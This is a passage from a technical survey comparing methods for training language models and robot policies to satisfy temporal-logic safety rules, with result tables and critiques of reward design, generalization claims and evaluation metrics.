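| Model and domain | Success before fine-tuning | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO | Unsafe | Impossible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
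| Qwen3-14B, Blocksworld | 2% | 70% | 88% | 2 → 0 | 24 → 12 |
| Qwen3-14B, Ferry | 0% | 86% | 96% | 10 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen3-14B, Grippers | 2% | 92% | 98% | 4 → 2 | 4 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Spanner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama-8B, Blocksworld | 0% | 50% | 78% | 2 → 2 | 38 → 16 |
| Llama-8B, Ferry | 0% | 80% | 88% | 16 → 4 | 4 → 8 |
| Llama-8B, Grippers | 0% | 66% | 82% | 8 → 2 | 22 → 14 |
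| Llama-8B, Spanner | 0% | 92% | 94% | 0 → 0 | 8 → 6 |

SFT again produced most of the improvement. GRPO then raised the number of successful plans from 174 to 191 out of 200 for Qwen3-14B and from 144 to 171 for Llama-8B. Unsafe plans fell from 8 to 1 for Qwen3-14B and from 13 to 4 for Llama-8B. Impossible actions also became rarer overall, so the drop in unsafe plans is a real improvement rather than a shift to impossible ones. Llama-8B on Ferry is a possible exception, with six fewer unsafe plans but two more impossible ones.

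Each percentage in the table is based on 50 problems, so one problem changes it by two points. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-14B's 88% on Blocksworld runs from about 76% to 94%. The pooled results are more reliable.

Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on Blocksworld alone. Its success rate rose from 0% to 66% after SFT and then to 82% after GRPO. Impossible actions fell from 98% to 20% and then to 8%. Unsafe plans rose from 2% to 10% after SFT, then fell to 4% after GRPO. The rate was low at first, when few plans got far enough to break a rule.

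The GRPO stage also uses a curriculum that shifts from easy problems to harder ones. A formula scores the difficulty of each problem, for example as the square of the number of blocks, and the scores divide each domain's problems into three levels. The share of easy problems falls from 70% in the early phase to 20% in the late phase, while the share of hard ones rises from 5% to 40%. This can hardly work as intended for Grippers, where difficulty is the product of the numbers of robots, rooms and objects. Every Grippers problem has one robot, three objects and three or four rooms, so the only possible scores are 9 and 12, which are too few for three levels.

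The team did not test the curriculum, the progress term or the order of the ladder separately, and it did not continue SFT for as long as GRPO ran. The results show that the second stage as a whole helped, but not which part was responsible.

### What "cross-domain" means

Fan and colleagues describe the results for the four domains as "cross-domain safety generalizability", which they define as solving new problems in the domains of the training set. They did not test the models on a fifth domain. They also claim in the abstract that the models generalize to "novel safety properties", but each domain has its own types of constraint, and the experiments introduce no new types at test time.

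Some test problems may not be new in substance. The Ferry problems have three or four locations and two or three cars. In the standard version of the domain, every car has a destination and the ferry can sail between any two locations, so only 301 different problems of this size exist, ignoring names and safety rules. A training set of 500 must therefore contain repeats, and many test problems probably differ from a training problem only in their names and safety rule.

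Blocksworld has far more variety, with over 22,000 different problems for six blocks alone. This makes it the best test of generalization among the four domains, and both models did worst on it.

The team also ran a Blocksworld task on a small desktop robot arm. The model's plan completed the task, while a plan that reproduced a rule violation caused a collision. The collision confirms that the rule addresses a physical hazard, but a single task can't show how reliable the model is.

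### SLoSa: progress as distance to the goal

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, measure progress by how close the plan came to the goal. When a plan fails, a classical planner computes d_res, the number of actions on the shortest path from the point of failure to the goal. With d_init as the same distance from the initial state, the progress is

$$\phi=\frac{d_{\text{init}}-d_{\text{res}}}{d_{\text{init}}+d_{\text{res}}+\epsilon},$$

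where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The value is near 1 at the goal, 0 for a plan that has come no closer and negative for one that has moved away. The reward is r = ℓ + (h − ℓ)(φ + 1)/2, where ℓ and h are the ends of the category's interval.

This removes the incentive to delay. In SLoSa, unsafe plans score between −0.6 and −0.4. If the goal is 10 actions away, a plan that repeatedly lifts and replaces a block before breaking a rule has progress of 0 and scores −0.50. A plan that gets halfway to the goal before breaking the rule has progress of 5/15 and scores about −0.47. SafeGen-LLM's formula scored the first plan higher.

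The distance depends on the actions and the goal but apparently not on the safety rules. The highest-scoring unsafe plan can therefore be one that takes a forbidden shortcut almost to the goal. That plan still scores below every safe, executable plan because the intervals do not overlap.

SLoSa also reverses part of SafeGen-LLM's reward order, scoring impossible actions (−0.9 to −0.7) below safety violations. Xu and colleagues reason that an impossible action leaves no complete trajectory to judge. Their order encourages the model to make plans executable first and safe second. This is less risky in their design because a verifier can reject unsafe plans before the robot moves. SafeGen-LLM's order is more cautious for a robot without a verifier. Neither team trained the same model with both orders.

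SLoSa also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, unlike SafeGen-LLM's printed formula. If a group contains only unsafe plans, half scoring −0.50 and half −0.47, their advantages become almost −1 and +1. The higher-scoring half is then reinforced as strongly as if it had succeeded and the other half had failed. SafeGen-LLM's formula would give advantages of about −0.015 and +0.015. SLoSa skips groups in which all the rewards are equal.

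### Rules that change the plan

Xu and colleagues check more carefully than earlier work that each safety rule makes a difference. They first use a planner to solve each problem without the rule, and keep the problem only if that first plan breaks the rule and another plan satisfies it. A model therefore cannot solve the problem by repeating the first plan. Some rules require an inspection or an intermediate stop, so an empty plan would violate them.

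To test this filter, the team trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on three data sets of equal size and gave each version the same 200 problems.

| Training plans | Reached the goal | Of these, unsafe | Safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Rules, half of which change the plan | 112 | 6 | 106 |
| Rules that always change the plan | 119 | 1 | 118 |

The model trained without rules usually broke them on the way to the goal. The difference between the second and third rows is much smaller, and the confidence intervals for their success rates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the strict filter is better than a mixture.

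The full training uses 1,000 prompts for SFT and 1,000 for GRPO, drawn from separate sets of problems. Half of the prompts are in PDDL and half in natural language. A larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, supplies extra solutions for 20% of the problems, and the verifier checks these too.

### Results and power use of SLoSa

The main test again has 200 problems from the four domains of SafeGen-LLM. All values are percentages, and the last two columns compare the models after SFT and after GRPO.

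| Model | Success before fine-tuning | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO | Unsafe | Impossible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 36.5 → 25.0 |
| Llama-8B | 0 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 30.5 → 18.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 30.5 → 22.0 |

GRPO helped all three models, and nearly all of the additional successes came from fewer impossible actions. Xu and colleagues present this stage as a way to "enforce safety alignment", but safety had little room to improve in this test. After SFT, the models wrote only three unsafe plans between them, and GRPO reduced this to one.

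Qwen3-14B reached 76.0% in SLoSa and 95.5% in SafeGen-LLM. These figures don't show which method is better, because SLoSa's test includes natural-language prompts and the original plan always violates its rules.

All three models ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, with weights compressed to 4 bits. They drew 17.85 to 26.41 watts on average and typically took 16 to 22 seconds per plan. That is fast enough for planning before a task begins but too slow for reacting to a person who steps in the way. Qwen3-4B used about 316 joules per plan. The paper calls this energy per accepted plan, but the figure is an average over all plans. At a success rate of 70.5%, a correct plan would use about 449 joules.

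In a test with a desktop robot arm, a vision-language model turned two pictures and a written rule into a PDDL3 problem. Qwen3-4B then wrote a plan, and the arm moved only if a verifier accepted it, after revisions if necessary. In 30 trials per model, the verifier accepted 17 plans from the SFT model and 19 from the GRPO model, and the arm completed 13 and 14 of them. The differences between the models are too small to mean much. The other nine accepted plans failed because the arm placed a block imprecisely or the stack went beyond its reach, and the formal description of the problem covered neither.

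Xu and colleagues also trained separate planners for two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. They report that SFT brought a large gain and GRPO a further one. Since each planner trained on data from its own simulator, these results show that the training method transfers between simulators, but they don't show whether a trained planner would.

### GLARE: automata that track an agent's progress

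Both ladders are reward machines only in the loose sense. *GLARE*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closest to a strict one for language models. It converts events from an agent's trajectory into symbols, translates these into LTL formulas and compiles the formulas into deterministic automata. As the agent progresses, transitions between automaton states produce the reward, so the agent can earn credit for completed stages even if it fails in the end.

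GLARE was tested in ALFWorld, where a language-model agent carries out household tasks in a simulated world, and not on a robot. Its success rate was 12.1% higher than that of ordinary GRPO and 8.1% higher than that of training with a language model as the judge, and it used 15% of the judge's computation. The formulas describe events from the agent's own trajectories rather than safety rules that a person wrote beforehand. The automata therefore reward progress through a task, and the results give no evidence about safety. A developer could add an automaton for a fixed rule such as "never enter the hot zone", but the published comparison does not include one.

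### TGPO: checking subgoals instead of actions

Impossible actions were the most common remaining failure in both SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa. One way to avoid them is to have a classical planner choose the actions. *TGPO* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B to break an instruction such as "Clean up the house for a festival gathering" into a list of small PDDL goals. The planner then finds actions for each goal.

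The reward is the product of two scores, R = R_feas · R_comp. R_feas is 1 if the planner can solve every subgoal and 0 otherwise, so a single unsolvable subgoal reduces the reward to zero. R_comp, between 0 and 1, is a larger language model's judgment of whether the plan fulfills the instruction. On difficult tasks, all eight attempts in a group may score zero. SafeGen-LLM's ladder solves this problem with partial credit.

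TGPO instead adds revised attempts to the group. When an attempt scores below a threshold, a large language model revises the attempt's list of steps. The model in training then continues from the revised list by writing its subgoals. The new attempt joins the group, and if it earns a high reward, the update reinforces both the subgoals and the revised steps.

| Training method | Easy tasks | Complex tasks | Abstract tasks |
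|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.2% | 71.1% | 38.1% |
| SFT and GRPO | 84.1% | 76.0% | 51.1% |
| SFT and TGPO | 88.1% | 77.3% | 70.2% |
| SFT and TGPO, writing actions directly | 72.4% | 55.4% | 44.1% |

The largest gain is on abstract tasks. Part of it may come from the 235-billion-parameter model that revises the steps, since the GRPO run had no such revision. The last row supports the use of subgoals, since the same method did much worse when the model had to write the actions itself.

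These percentages do not measure safety. The planner guarantees that the actions are possible in its world model, but Liu and colleagues include no temporal-logic rules, and language models judge whether the plan fulfills the instruction. "Never" conditions would be straightforward to add to the planner. A rule such as "enter the tool shed at most once" would be harder because the planner handles the subgoals one after another. Each part could follow the rule while the whole plan breaks it, as with the two drilling plans in the discussion of verified components.

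### DPO against GRPO for planners

DPO sometimes works better than GRPO. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for a language model that writes plans in a game world called CrafText. A separate agent carries out each plan, and its success rate over repeated attempts is the plan's score. The agent succeeded in 11% of cases with the original planner, 18% after the planner was fine-tuned with GRPO, and 21% after it was fine-tuned with DPO. The number of instructions that the agent never solved fell from 234 to 175 with GRPO and 166 with DPO.

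Volovikova and colleagues suggest that DPO did better because the planner only has to rank alternative plans for the same instruction, while reward sizes vary between instructions. This is not fully convincing, because GRPO also compares plans for the same instruction, and its standard form divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes most differences in scale. Noise may be a better explanation. A plan's score depends on the agent's luck and skill, and GRPO uses the exact size of each difference in score, whereas DPO uses only which plan scored higher.

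VAL has no such noise because it always gives the same plan the same verdict. The result is therefore weak evidence about robot planning with a formal checker. The difference is also small, at three percentage points, and the comparison covers one planner in one game.

A fair test would use the same starting model, validator and number of sampled plans for both methods. It would also draw DPO's pairs from the current model at regular intervals, since DPO does not require fixed pairs.

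## Putting the logic into the training loss or the network's input

A validator gives the model only a score for a finished plan. Two other designs use the formula more directly. The first adds a differentiable version of the formula to the training loss, so that training can compute how a small change in each output probability would affect compliance. The second gives the network the formula as an input, so that one model can follow many specifications.

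Most of this work does not fine-tune a language model. Of the systems below, only Logic-VLA starts from a pre-trained model that includes one. The others train smaller networks for specific tasks.

### An automaton that reads probabilities

In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) train transformers on a fixed set of recorded runs and add a penalty for breaking a temporal rule. They first compile the rule, written in LTL over finite runs, into a deterministic finite automaton.

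An ordinary automaton is in one state at a time. The differentiable version keeps a probability b_t(q) for each state q. If the model gives symbol σ the probability x_t(σ) at step t, and δ is the automaton's transition function, then

$$b_t(q')=\sum_{q,\sigma:\;\delta(q,\sigma)=q'} b_{t-1}(q)\,x_t(\sigma),\qquad P_{\text{acc}}=\sum_{q\in F} b_T(q),$$

where F is the set of accepting states and T the last step. The training loss is

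$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,(-\log P_{\text{acc}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}.$$

Here 𝓛_data is the usual error in predicting the recorded runs, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the rule.

The rule "never hot, and eventually at the goal" can be written as an automaton that starts in "waiting" and accepts only in "done". Suppose the model's probabilities for hot, goal and neither are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at the first step and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 at the second.

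| Automaton state | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Done | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.57 |
| Failed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 |

The probability of acceptance is 0.57, so the penalty is −ln 0.57, or about 0.56. If the model moved 0.1 of probability from "hot" to "neither" at the first step, the probability of acceptance would rise to 0.63 and the penalty would fall to 0.46. Backpropagation computes the effect of all such changes at once.

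The example treats the two steps as independent, but a transformer's second step depends on its first. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible run, so Ansarifard and colleagues average over a sample of runs. Choosing a single token at each step would block the gradient, so they use Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and returns a blend of tokens. At a low temperature, the blend is almost a single token.

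Blended tokens can make the automaton compute the wrong acceptance probability. Suppose a rule forbids a robot from changing sides as it passes an obstacle, and the robot always complies, choosing left or right with equal probability. If the sampled tokens are half "left" and half "right" at both steps, the automaton computes an acceptance probability of 0.5 instead of 1, because it also counts the combinations left-right and right-left.

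### Results on a grid with bombs

The team tested the loss with two kinds of transformer on ColourBomb, a grid world with walls, bombs and colored goal cells. A Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards one token at a time, so the automaton can read the predicted states directly. A Decision Transformer predicts only actions, so it needs a second network trained to predict how actions change the state. If that network is wrong, the loss rewards compliance in states that the actions would not actually produce.

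Each cell shows the result without the logic loss, then the result with it at the best-performing α. The return is the average total reward per run.

| Model and rule | Rule satisfied | Reached goal | Hit a bomb | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, no bombs (α = 0.4) | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 100% → 0% | −1.35 → −1.44 |
| Decision Transformer, no bombs and reach goal (α = 0.9) | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | −1.35 → 0.87 |
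| Trajectory Transformer, no bombs (α = 0.8) | 35.3% → 49.9% | 1.8% → 2.7% | 64.7% → 47.0% | −0.93 → −0.79 |
| Trajectory Transformer, no bombs and reach goal (α = 0.1) | 1.8% → 4.7% | 1.8% → 4.7% | 64.7% → 65.0% | −0.93 → −0.90 |

The loss reduced reward by almost nothing here, but the baselines earned little reward to begin with. The original Decision Transformer hit a bomb every time. The perfect scores also come from very few training runs. The paper mentions three random seeds in one place and "both seeds" in another, and the 50% means that one of two seeds reached the goal. For the Trajectory Transformer, the full rule still failed in 95% of runs. Ansarifard and colleagues call the results preliminary and cannot explain the gap between the two models.

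The two rates in one row, 49.9% and 47.0%, should also sum to 100%, because every run either satisfies "no bombs" or hits a bomb. The remaining 3.1% of runs may lack the end marker that the automaton requires to accept a run.

Applying this loss to a language model's written plan would be harder. The text "move west" does not show whether the robot enters the hot zone, which depends on where it started. The loss would need a differentiable model of what each action does, whereas VAL needs only an ordinary PDDL description.

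### Logic-VLA: the formula as extra tokens

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from SafeNet's) starts from the pre-trained VLA π0.5 and adds an STL formula as a third input. The written instruction still sets the task, such as flying a drone through several regions in order, and the formula adds a requirement on the flight path.

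The encoder comes from *TeLoGraF* (2025), an earlier trajectory generator, and treats the formula as a graph. For example, the formula □_[0,7](x ≥ 2) has one node for "always", with the time bounds 0 and 7, and one for "≥", with the signal x and the threshold 2. A graph network passes information from each part of the formula to the operator above it. The average over all nodes becomes a few extra tokens after the image and language tokens. The encoder is first trained separately to predict the robustness of recorded flights, so it learns how thresholds and time windows affect robustness.

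The encoder's operators are "and", "or", "not", "always", "eventually" and the two comparisons. The encoder has no "until", so a user would have to spell out an "until" rule step by step.

Training starts with 3,000 collision-free flights in simulated warehouses. A monitor checks them against randomly generated formulas, and each flight becomes a demonstration for formulas it satisfies. This yields training data for 1,224 formulas without a planner solving any of them. After supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, the team trains the model on 13,494 pairs of similar flights, one satisfying the formula and one violating it.

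DPO would need the probability of each flight, which is expensive to compute for π0.5 because it produces movements by gradually turning random noise into an action sequence. Logic-VLA uses the model's error ℓ in reproducing a flight as a substitute. The preference for the satisfying flight (+) over the violating one (−) is

$$\Delta=\beta\big[(\ell^{+}_{\text{ref}}-\ell^{+}_{\theta})-(\ell^{-}_{\text{ref}}-\ell^{-}_{\theta})\big],$$

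where "ref" marks the frozen model from the end of SFT. Training moves Δ toward a fixed target instead of increasing it without limit. A model could raise Δ by getting worse at both flights, as long as it got worse faster at the violating one, so a second term penalizes any loss of accuracy on the satisfying flight.

### What happens with new formulas

The tests used formulas from the training data, formulas with the same structures but new thresholds and time windows, and formulas whose structures were not in the training data. "Task" is the share of flights that reached all target regions in order.

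| Method | Seen: rule / task | New numbers: rule / task | New structure: rule / task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3% / 90.5% | 50.0% / 93.9% | 56.8% / 89.3% |
| SFT with formula | 61.7% / 87.2% | 59.5% / 91.2% | 64.5% / 85.2% |
| SFT plus robustness in the loss | 76.2% / 68.5% | 71.1% / 75.9% | 77.5% / 68.6% |
| The same, with double weight | 78.8% / 45.0% | 72.1% / 47.4% | 81.8% / 42.0% |
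| Logic-VLA | 82.0% / 89.0% | 74.8% / 92.2% | 82.0% / 87.5% |

Logic-VLA satisfied 82.0% of both the familiar formulas and the new structures, but the new structures were easier, since a model that never received the formula satisfied 56.8% of them by chance. Logic-VLA's gain over that model was 40.7 percentage points on familiar formulas and about 25 on each kind of new formula. It did generalize, but less well than the raw rates suggest. The new structures came from only three templates.

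The paper reports rule success and task success separately, so the share of flights that achieved both on seen formulas could be anywhere from 71% to 82%. Every formula concerned only the drone's x, y and z position, so the tests did not include rules about things the camera must recognize, such as people.

The methods in the third and fourth rows add a smoothed form of STL robustness to the SFT loss of a pre-trained model, so they are the tests of the first design closest to this report's subject. Rule satisfaction rose, but the drones increasingly abandoned their task. Robustness keeps growing after a flight has satisfied the rule, so training continues to push for a larger margin. SafeNet avoids this incentive because its score has a fixed maximum.

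Smoothing can also change the verdict. A common smooth replacement for the minimum is

$$\text{smin}_k(r_1,\dots,r_n)=-\tfrac1k\ln\sum_i e^{-k r_i}.$$

With k = 10, a robot that stays 0.2 inside its permitted area for ten steps scores 0.2 − 0.23 = −0.03, which counts as a violation even though the exact robustness is 0.2. The matching formula for the maximum gives a robot that stays 0.2 outside its goal for ten steps a score of +0.03, which counts as reaching the goal. A larger k reduces the error but concentrates the gradient on the worst step.

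### GraF-VTA: connecting the formula to the image

Logic-VLA compresses the whole formula into one vector before the network combines it with the images. *Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate token for each node of the formula. A node can refer to "object 3" without giving its coordinates, so the network has to find the object in the image. Attention layers pass information in both directions between the nodes and the image regions, and an extra training loss rewards attention to the right region.

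*GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the same team's successor, adds earlier camera frames to the input and replans after every few actions. Its image encoder is ResNet18, a small standard network, and a second network turns noise into trajectories. Neither version contains a pre-trained language or vision-language model. Both learn by imitating trajectories that satisfy the given formula.

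GraF-VTA can also take an automaton as input. The same requirement can be written as different formulas ("never hot" and "not eventually hot"), while an automaton shows directly which event sequences count as success. A separately pre-trained encoder turns the automaton into 32 numbers, leaving out the time windows. On 128 robot-arm tasks, adding the automaton did not change the overall success rate. Judging by the rates for each task type, the model succeeded on three more tasks with partly ordered goals, two fewer tasks with several goals and one fewer sequence task.

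The main measure, Success@K, counts a task as solved if at least one of K attempts satisfies the formula. These results are for a simulated car:

| System | One attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MSP, an earlier planner | 0.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Logic-VLA, adapted | 1.6% | 14.1% | 27.3% |
| GraF-VTA | 17.2% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

The first column matters most for safety because the car drives each attempt to the end before it is scored, so a success on attempt 900 may follow 899 violations. GraF-VTA broke the rule or missed the goal on 83% of first attempts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Success@K measures coverage rather than reliable selection.

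Logic-VLA's low score is weak evidence about the value of pre-training. GraF-VTA adapted Logic-VLA to an unfamiliar vehicle and to simplified images that mark the relevant objects, which removes much of the benefit of pre-training on real pictures.

Both papers provide less evidence than Logic-VLA about how their methods handle new formulas. Vision-TL-Action's 128 robot-arm test formulas do not overlap with those used to choose its design. But both papers group their main results by task type, not by whether a formula's structure appeared in training. *TeLoGraF*, which both build on, lists unfamiliar formulas as a problem for future research.

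### Updating the formula as the robot moves

In Logic-VLA and GraF-VTA, the encoded formula stays the same throughout the task, and the network must infer from the images which parts are complete. Adding one earlier camera frame raised GraF-VTA's Success@256 on the robot arm from 53.9% to 61.7%.

In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) give the network only the requirements that remain, so stages the agent has completed no longer appear in the input. They compute these requirements with the same rewriting that turned the workshop rule into an automaton.

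This works only if the agent can recognize when it has completed each stage. A second network, trained using the Neural Reward Machines of Umili and colleagues, learns to do this from images, the formula and whether each run succeeded. On new formulas, the agent performed nearly as well as one given perfect labels. The tests used a reinforcement learning agent in two simulated worlds, not a language model, and the new formulas contained the same symbols as the training formulas.

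### Differences from reward-based training

The logic loss has its clearest advantage when a model almost always fails. The derivative of −log P_acc with respect to P_acc is −1/P_acc, so the loss pushes hardest toward compliance when acceptance is rare, whereas GRPO gets no training signal when all eight plans in a group are equally bad. None of these papers compares a logic loss with GRPO on the same model. In Logic-VLA's tests, training on preference pairs led to higher rule and task success than training with the robustness loss.

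Easier reuse is a weaker argument for a special formula encoder, because SafeNet and SafeGen-LLM also receive their rules in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested writing the formula into the instruction instead, keeping the rest of the training the same. Satisfaction was 66.5% on seen formulas, compared with 82.0% with the encoder. On formulas with new numbers, it was 70.1%, compared with 74.8%. Chance may explain part of this smaller difference, because the test had only 99 combinations of task, formula and warehouse.

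Text also has no fixed vocabulary. Logic-VLA's encoder has one slot per signal, so a rule about battery charge would require a new slot and more training. Even reshuffling known symbols can lower performance. In one test of Vision-TL-Action, each object had its own color, and the team swapped the object numbers in the formula and the colors in the image in the same way. The task was logically unchanged, but Success@1024 on the robot arm fell from 65.9% to 46.6%. The network had partly learned specific number-color pairs instead of a general rule for matching them.

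A reward from an exact checker avoids the errors introduced by blending tokens and smoothing minimums, although mistakes in the world model can still make it wrong. Developers who train with an approximate loss can run the exact checker on the finished trajectories, as the evaluations above do. *TeLoGraF* recommends also adding a safety filter or a backup policy before any robot uses its plans.

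## Training the model to write the formula or the reward machine

Logic-VLA and GraF-VTA receive a finished formula. Other systems use a language model to translate a natural-language instruction into the specification. A second program then produces the robot's behavior. That program may be a solver that computes a path or a reinforcement learner that trains a separate policy.

Any path the solver returns satisfies the formula, at least in the solver's model of the robot and the map. The language model can no longer break a rule by choosing a bad action, but it can still write the wrong rule. The solver never receives the user's instruction, so it can return a path that satisfies the formula but not the instruction.

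Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, print such a case without remarking on it. A simulated drone must avoid two obstacles and reach a goal, and "along the way" it must visit one of two intermediate targets. Their model translated this as

$$(\Diamond_{[0,T]}\,t_1\vee\Diamond_{[0,T]}\,t_2)\wedge\Diamond_{[0,T]}\,\text{goal}\wedge\Box_{[0,T]}\,\neg o_1\wedge\Box_{[0,T]}\,\neg o_2.$$

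The formula omits the required order, so a drone that flies to the goal first and visits a target afterward also satisfies it. The solver's path happened to visit a target first, so the simulation did not reveal the mistake. Adding the clause ¬goal 𝒰 (t₁ ∨ t₂) would have enforced the order.

### Training a translator for drone instructions

According to Ping and colleagues, early translators often accepted only restricted English, and later ones needed large sets of annotated examples. Their translator is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with only half a billion parameters. They took 20,000 training pairs from NL2TL, an existing collection of English sentences and matching formulas. They gave each sentence and its correct formula to a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote out the reasoning that connects them, such as which time bounds and operators the sentence implies.

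SFT with low-rank adaptation then taught the small model to write the reasoning first and the formula second. GRPO followed, with a reward that adds up four terms:

- **Format:** the score depends on whether both, one or neither of the required output sections are present.
- **Length:** the model earns k₄ · min(L, L_max) for L tokens of reasoning.
- **Syntax:** a valid formula earns k₅ and an invalid one loses k₅. A valid formula uses only known variables and complete operators.
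- **Similarity:** the model earns k₆ times the BLEU score, which measures how closely the text of the formula matches the reference.

Ping and colleagues do not give values for the coefficients. They describe the length term as a penalty on verbosity, but it never subtracts from the reward. Below L_max, every extra token raises the reward whether or not it helps the translation.

### Why a similar formula can have the wrong meaning

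They call the fourth term a correctness reward, but BLEU comes from machine translation and compares only sequences of tokens. In its usual form, it computes the proportion of the candidate's single tokens, pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, and penalizes candidates that are too short.

Suppose the correct formula is □_[0,60] ¬hot ∧ ◇_[0,20] goal, which means "stay out of the hot zone for 60 seconds and reach the goal within 20 seconds." The formula has eight tokens if each time window counts as one. The following comparison is not from the paper.

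| Candidate | Matching sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens | BLEU | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇_[0,60] ¬hot ∧ ◇_[0,20] goal | 7/8, 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 | 0.84 | Wrong: the robot must be outside the hot zone only once |
| ¬◇_[0,60] hot ∧ ◇_[0,20] goal | 7/8, 4/7, 3/6, 2/5 | 0.56 | Correct: "not eventually hot" means "never hot" |

The first candidate removes the safety rule almost entirely by changing one symbol, yet it scores higher than the correct candidate. Both are syntactically valid. If a GRPO group contained only these two, with reasoning of equal length, training would make the wrong formula more likely and the correct one less likely. BLEU also treats numbers as tokens, so changing a deadline from 20 seconds to 21 lowers the score as much as changing it to 2,000.

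An exact copy of the reference still earns the highest similarity score. After SFT the model probably writes most formulas in the style of the data set, so such groups may be rare. A safer reward would depend on whether the formula means the same as the reference. For LTL over finite runs, a program can translate both formulas into automata and check whether they accept the same runs. For STL, it could at least check whether both formulas give the same results on many sample trajectories.

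### What the accuracy figures cover

Ping and colleagues tested the translators on 4,000 held-out pairs from NL2TL. A translation counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly after a program standardizes the notation.

| Model | Parameters | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, prompted only | 0.5 billion | 45.2% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.22 billion | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned without reasoning | 0.5 billion | 93.3% |
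| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned with reasoning and GRPO | 0.5 billion | 98.0% |

The paper's text reports a gain of 5.8 percentage points over fine-tuning without reasoning, but the figures in its table differ by 4.7 points. The final model also used both written reasoning and GRPO, which that version lacked, and the table has no row for the model before GRPO that would separate their effects. A training curve does show accuracy still rising during GRPO.

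At 98.0%, about 80 of the 4,000 translations do not match. Some of these may be correct formulas written in a different form. How well the result transfers is more uncertain, because the test and training sentences come from the same collection. The paper prints only four drone instructions with their translations, and one of those translations omits the order of the visits.

A second translation is also weaker than its instruction. For an outdoor test flight, the drone had to "search" three rescue areas within 60 seconds and avoid five no-fly zones. The formula contains ◇_[0,60] for each area, which only requires the drone to be inside the area at a single step, so a path that just crossed a corner of each area would also have satisfied it. The flight succeeded, and the drone detected a person waiting for rescue in one of the areas.

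### From the formula to a flight path

The solver works on a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which the constraints are linear and some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each part of the formula gets a variable z at each step, and z = 1 requires that part to hold. For a comparison μ(x_k) ≥ 0 on the drone's state x_k, the main constraint is

$$\mu(x_k)+(1-z)\,M\;\ge\;\gamma,$$

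where M is a very large constant and γ ≥ 0 is a safety margin that the solver tries to increase. If z = 1, the comparison must hold with margin γ. If z = 0, the large constant makes the constraint trivial. For "and", z can be at most the value of each part; for "or", it can be at most their sum. The solver must set z = 1 for the whole formula and respect the drone's limits on speed and acceleration.

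These constraints apply only at the time steps. The simulations used steps of one second and a top speed of 5 meters per second, so a drone could travel 5 meters between two checks and cut the corner of an obstacle. Enlarging the obstacles in the map would reduce this risk.

Sometimes no path satisfies the formula. In one simulation, the drone had to reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle on the direct route made that impossible. The repair procedure has three steps:

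1. The solver finds a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold, and the system traces them back to parts of the formula.
2. A language model receives the instruction, the formula and the conflicting parts. For each part, it chooses whether to relax the time window or the condition on the drone's state.
3. The solver determines how much to relax it, with a penalty on large changes. The planner then solves the revised formula without any slack.

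Here the procedure extended the deadline to 30 seconds. It never offers the language model the obstacle and no-fly rules as candidates for relaxation, so a bad choice by the model cannot remove them.

Ping and colleagues describe no extra training for the repair step and no user approval of the change. Extending a deadline by ten seconds may be acceptable for a delivery, but not if the deadline is when the battery runs out or an air corridor closes. A user would have to know that such a deadline needs the same protection as an obstacle.

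Repair starts only when the solver finds no path, so a formula that is feasible but wrong, like the one that left out "along the way", reaches the planner uncorrected.

### ARM-FM: reward machines from prompts

In *ARM-FM*, Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) generate reward machines in the strict sense, without fine-tuning the language model. For all but one group of tests, they prompt GPT-4o with a description of the task and a picture of the environment. One copy of the model writes the machine's states, transitions and rewards, and a second copy criticizes the draft over several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round.

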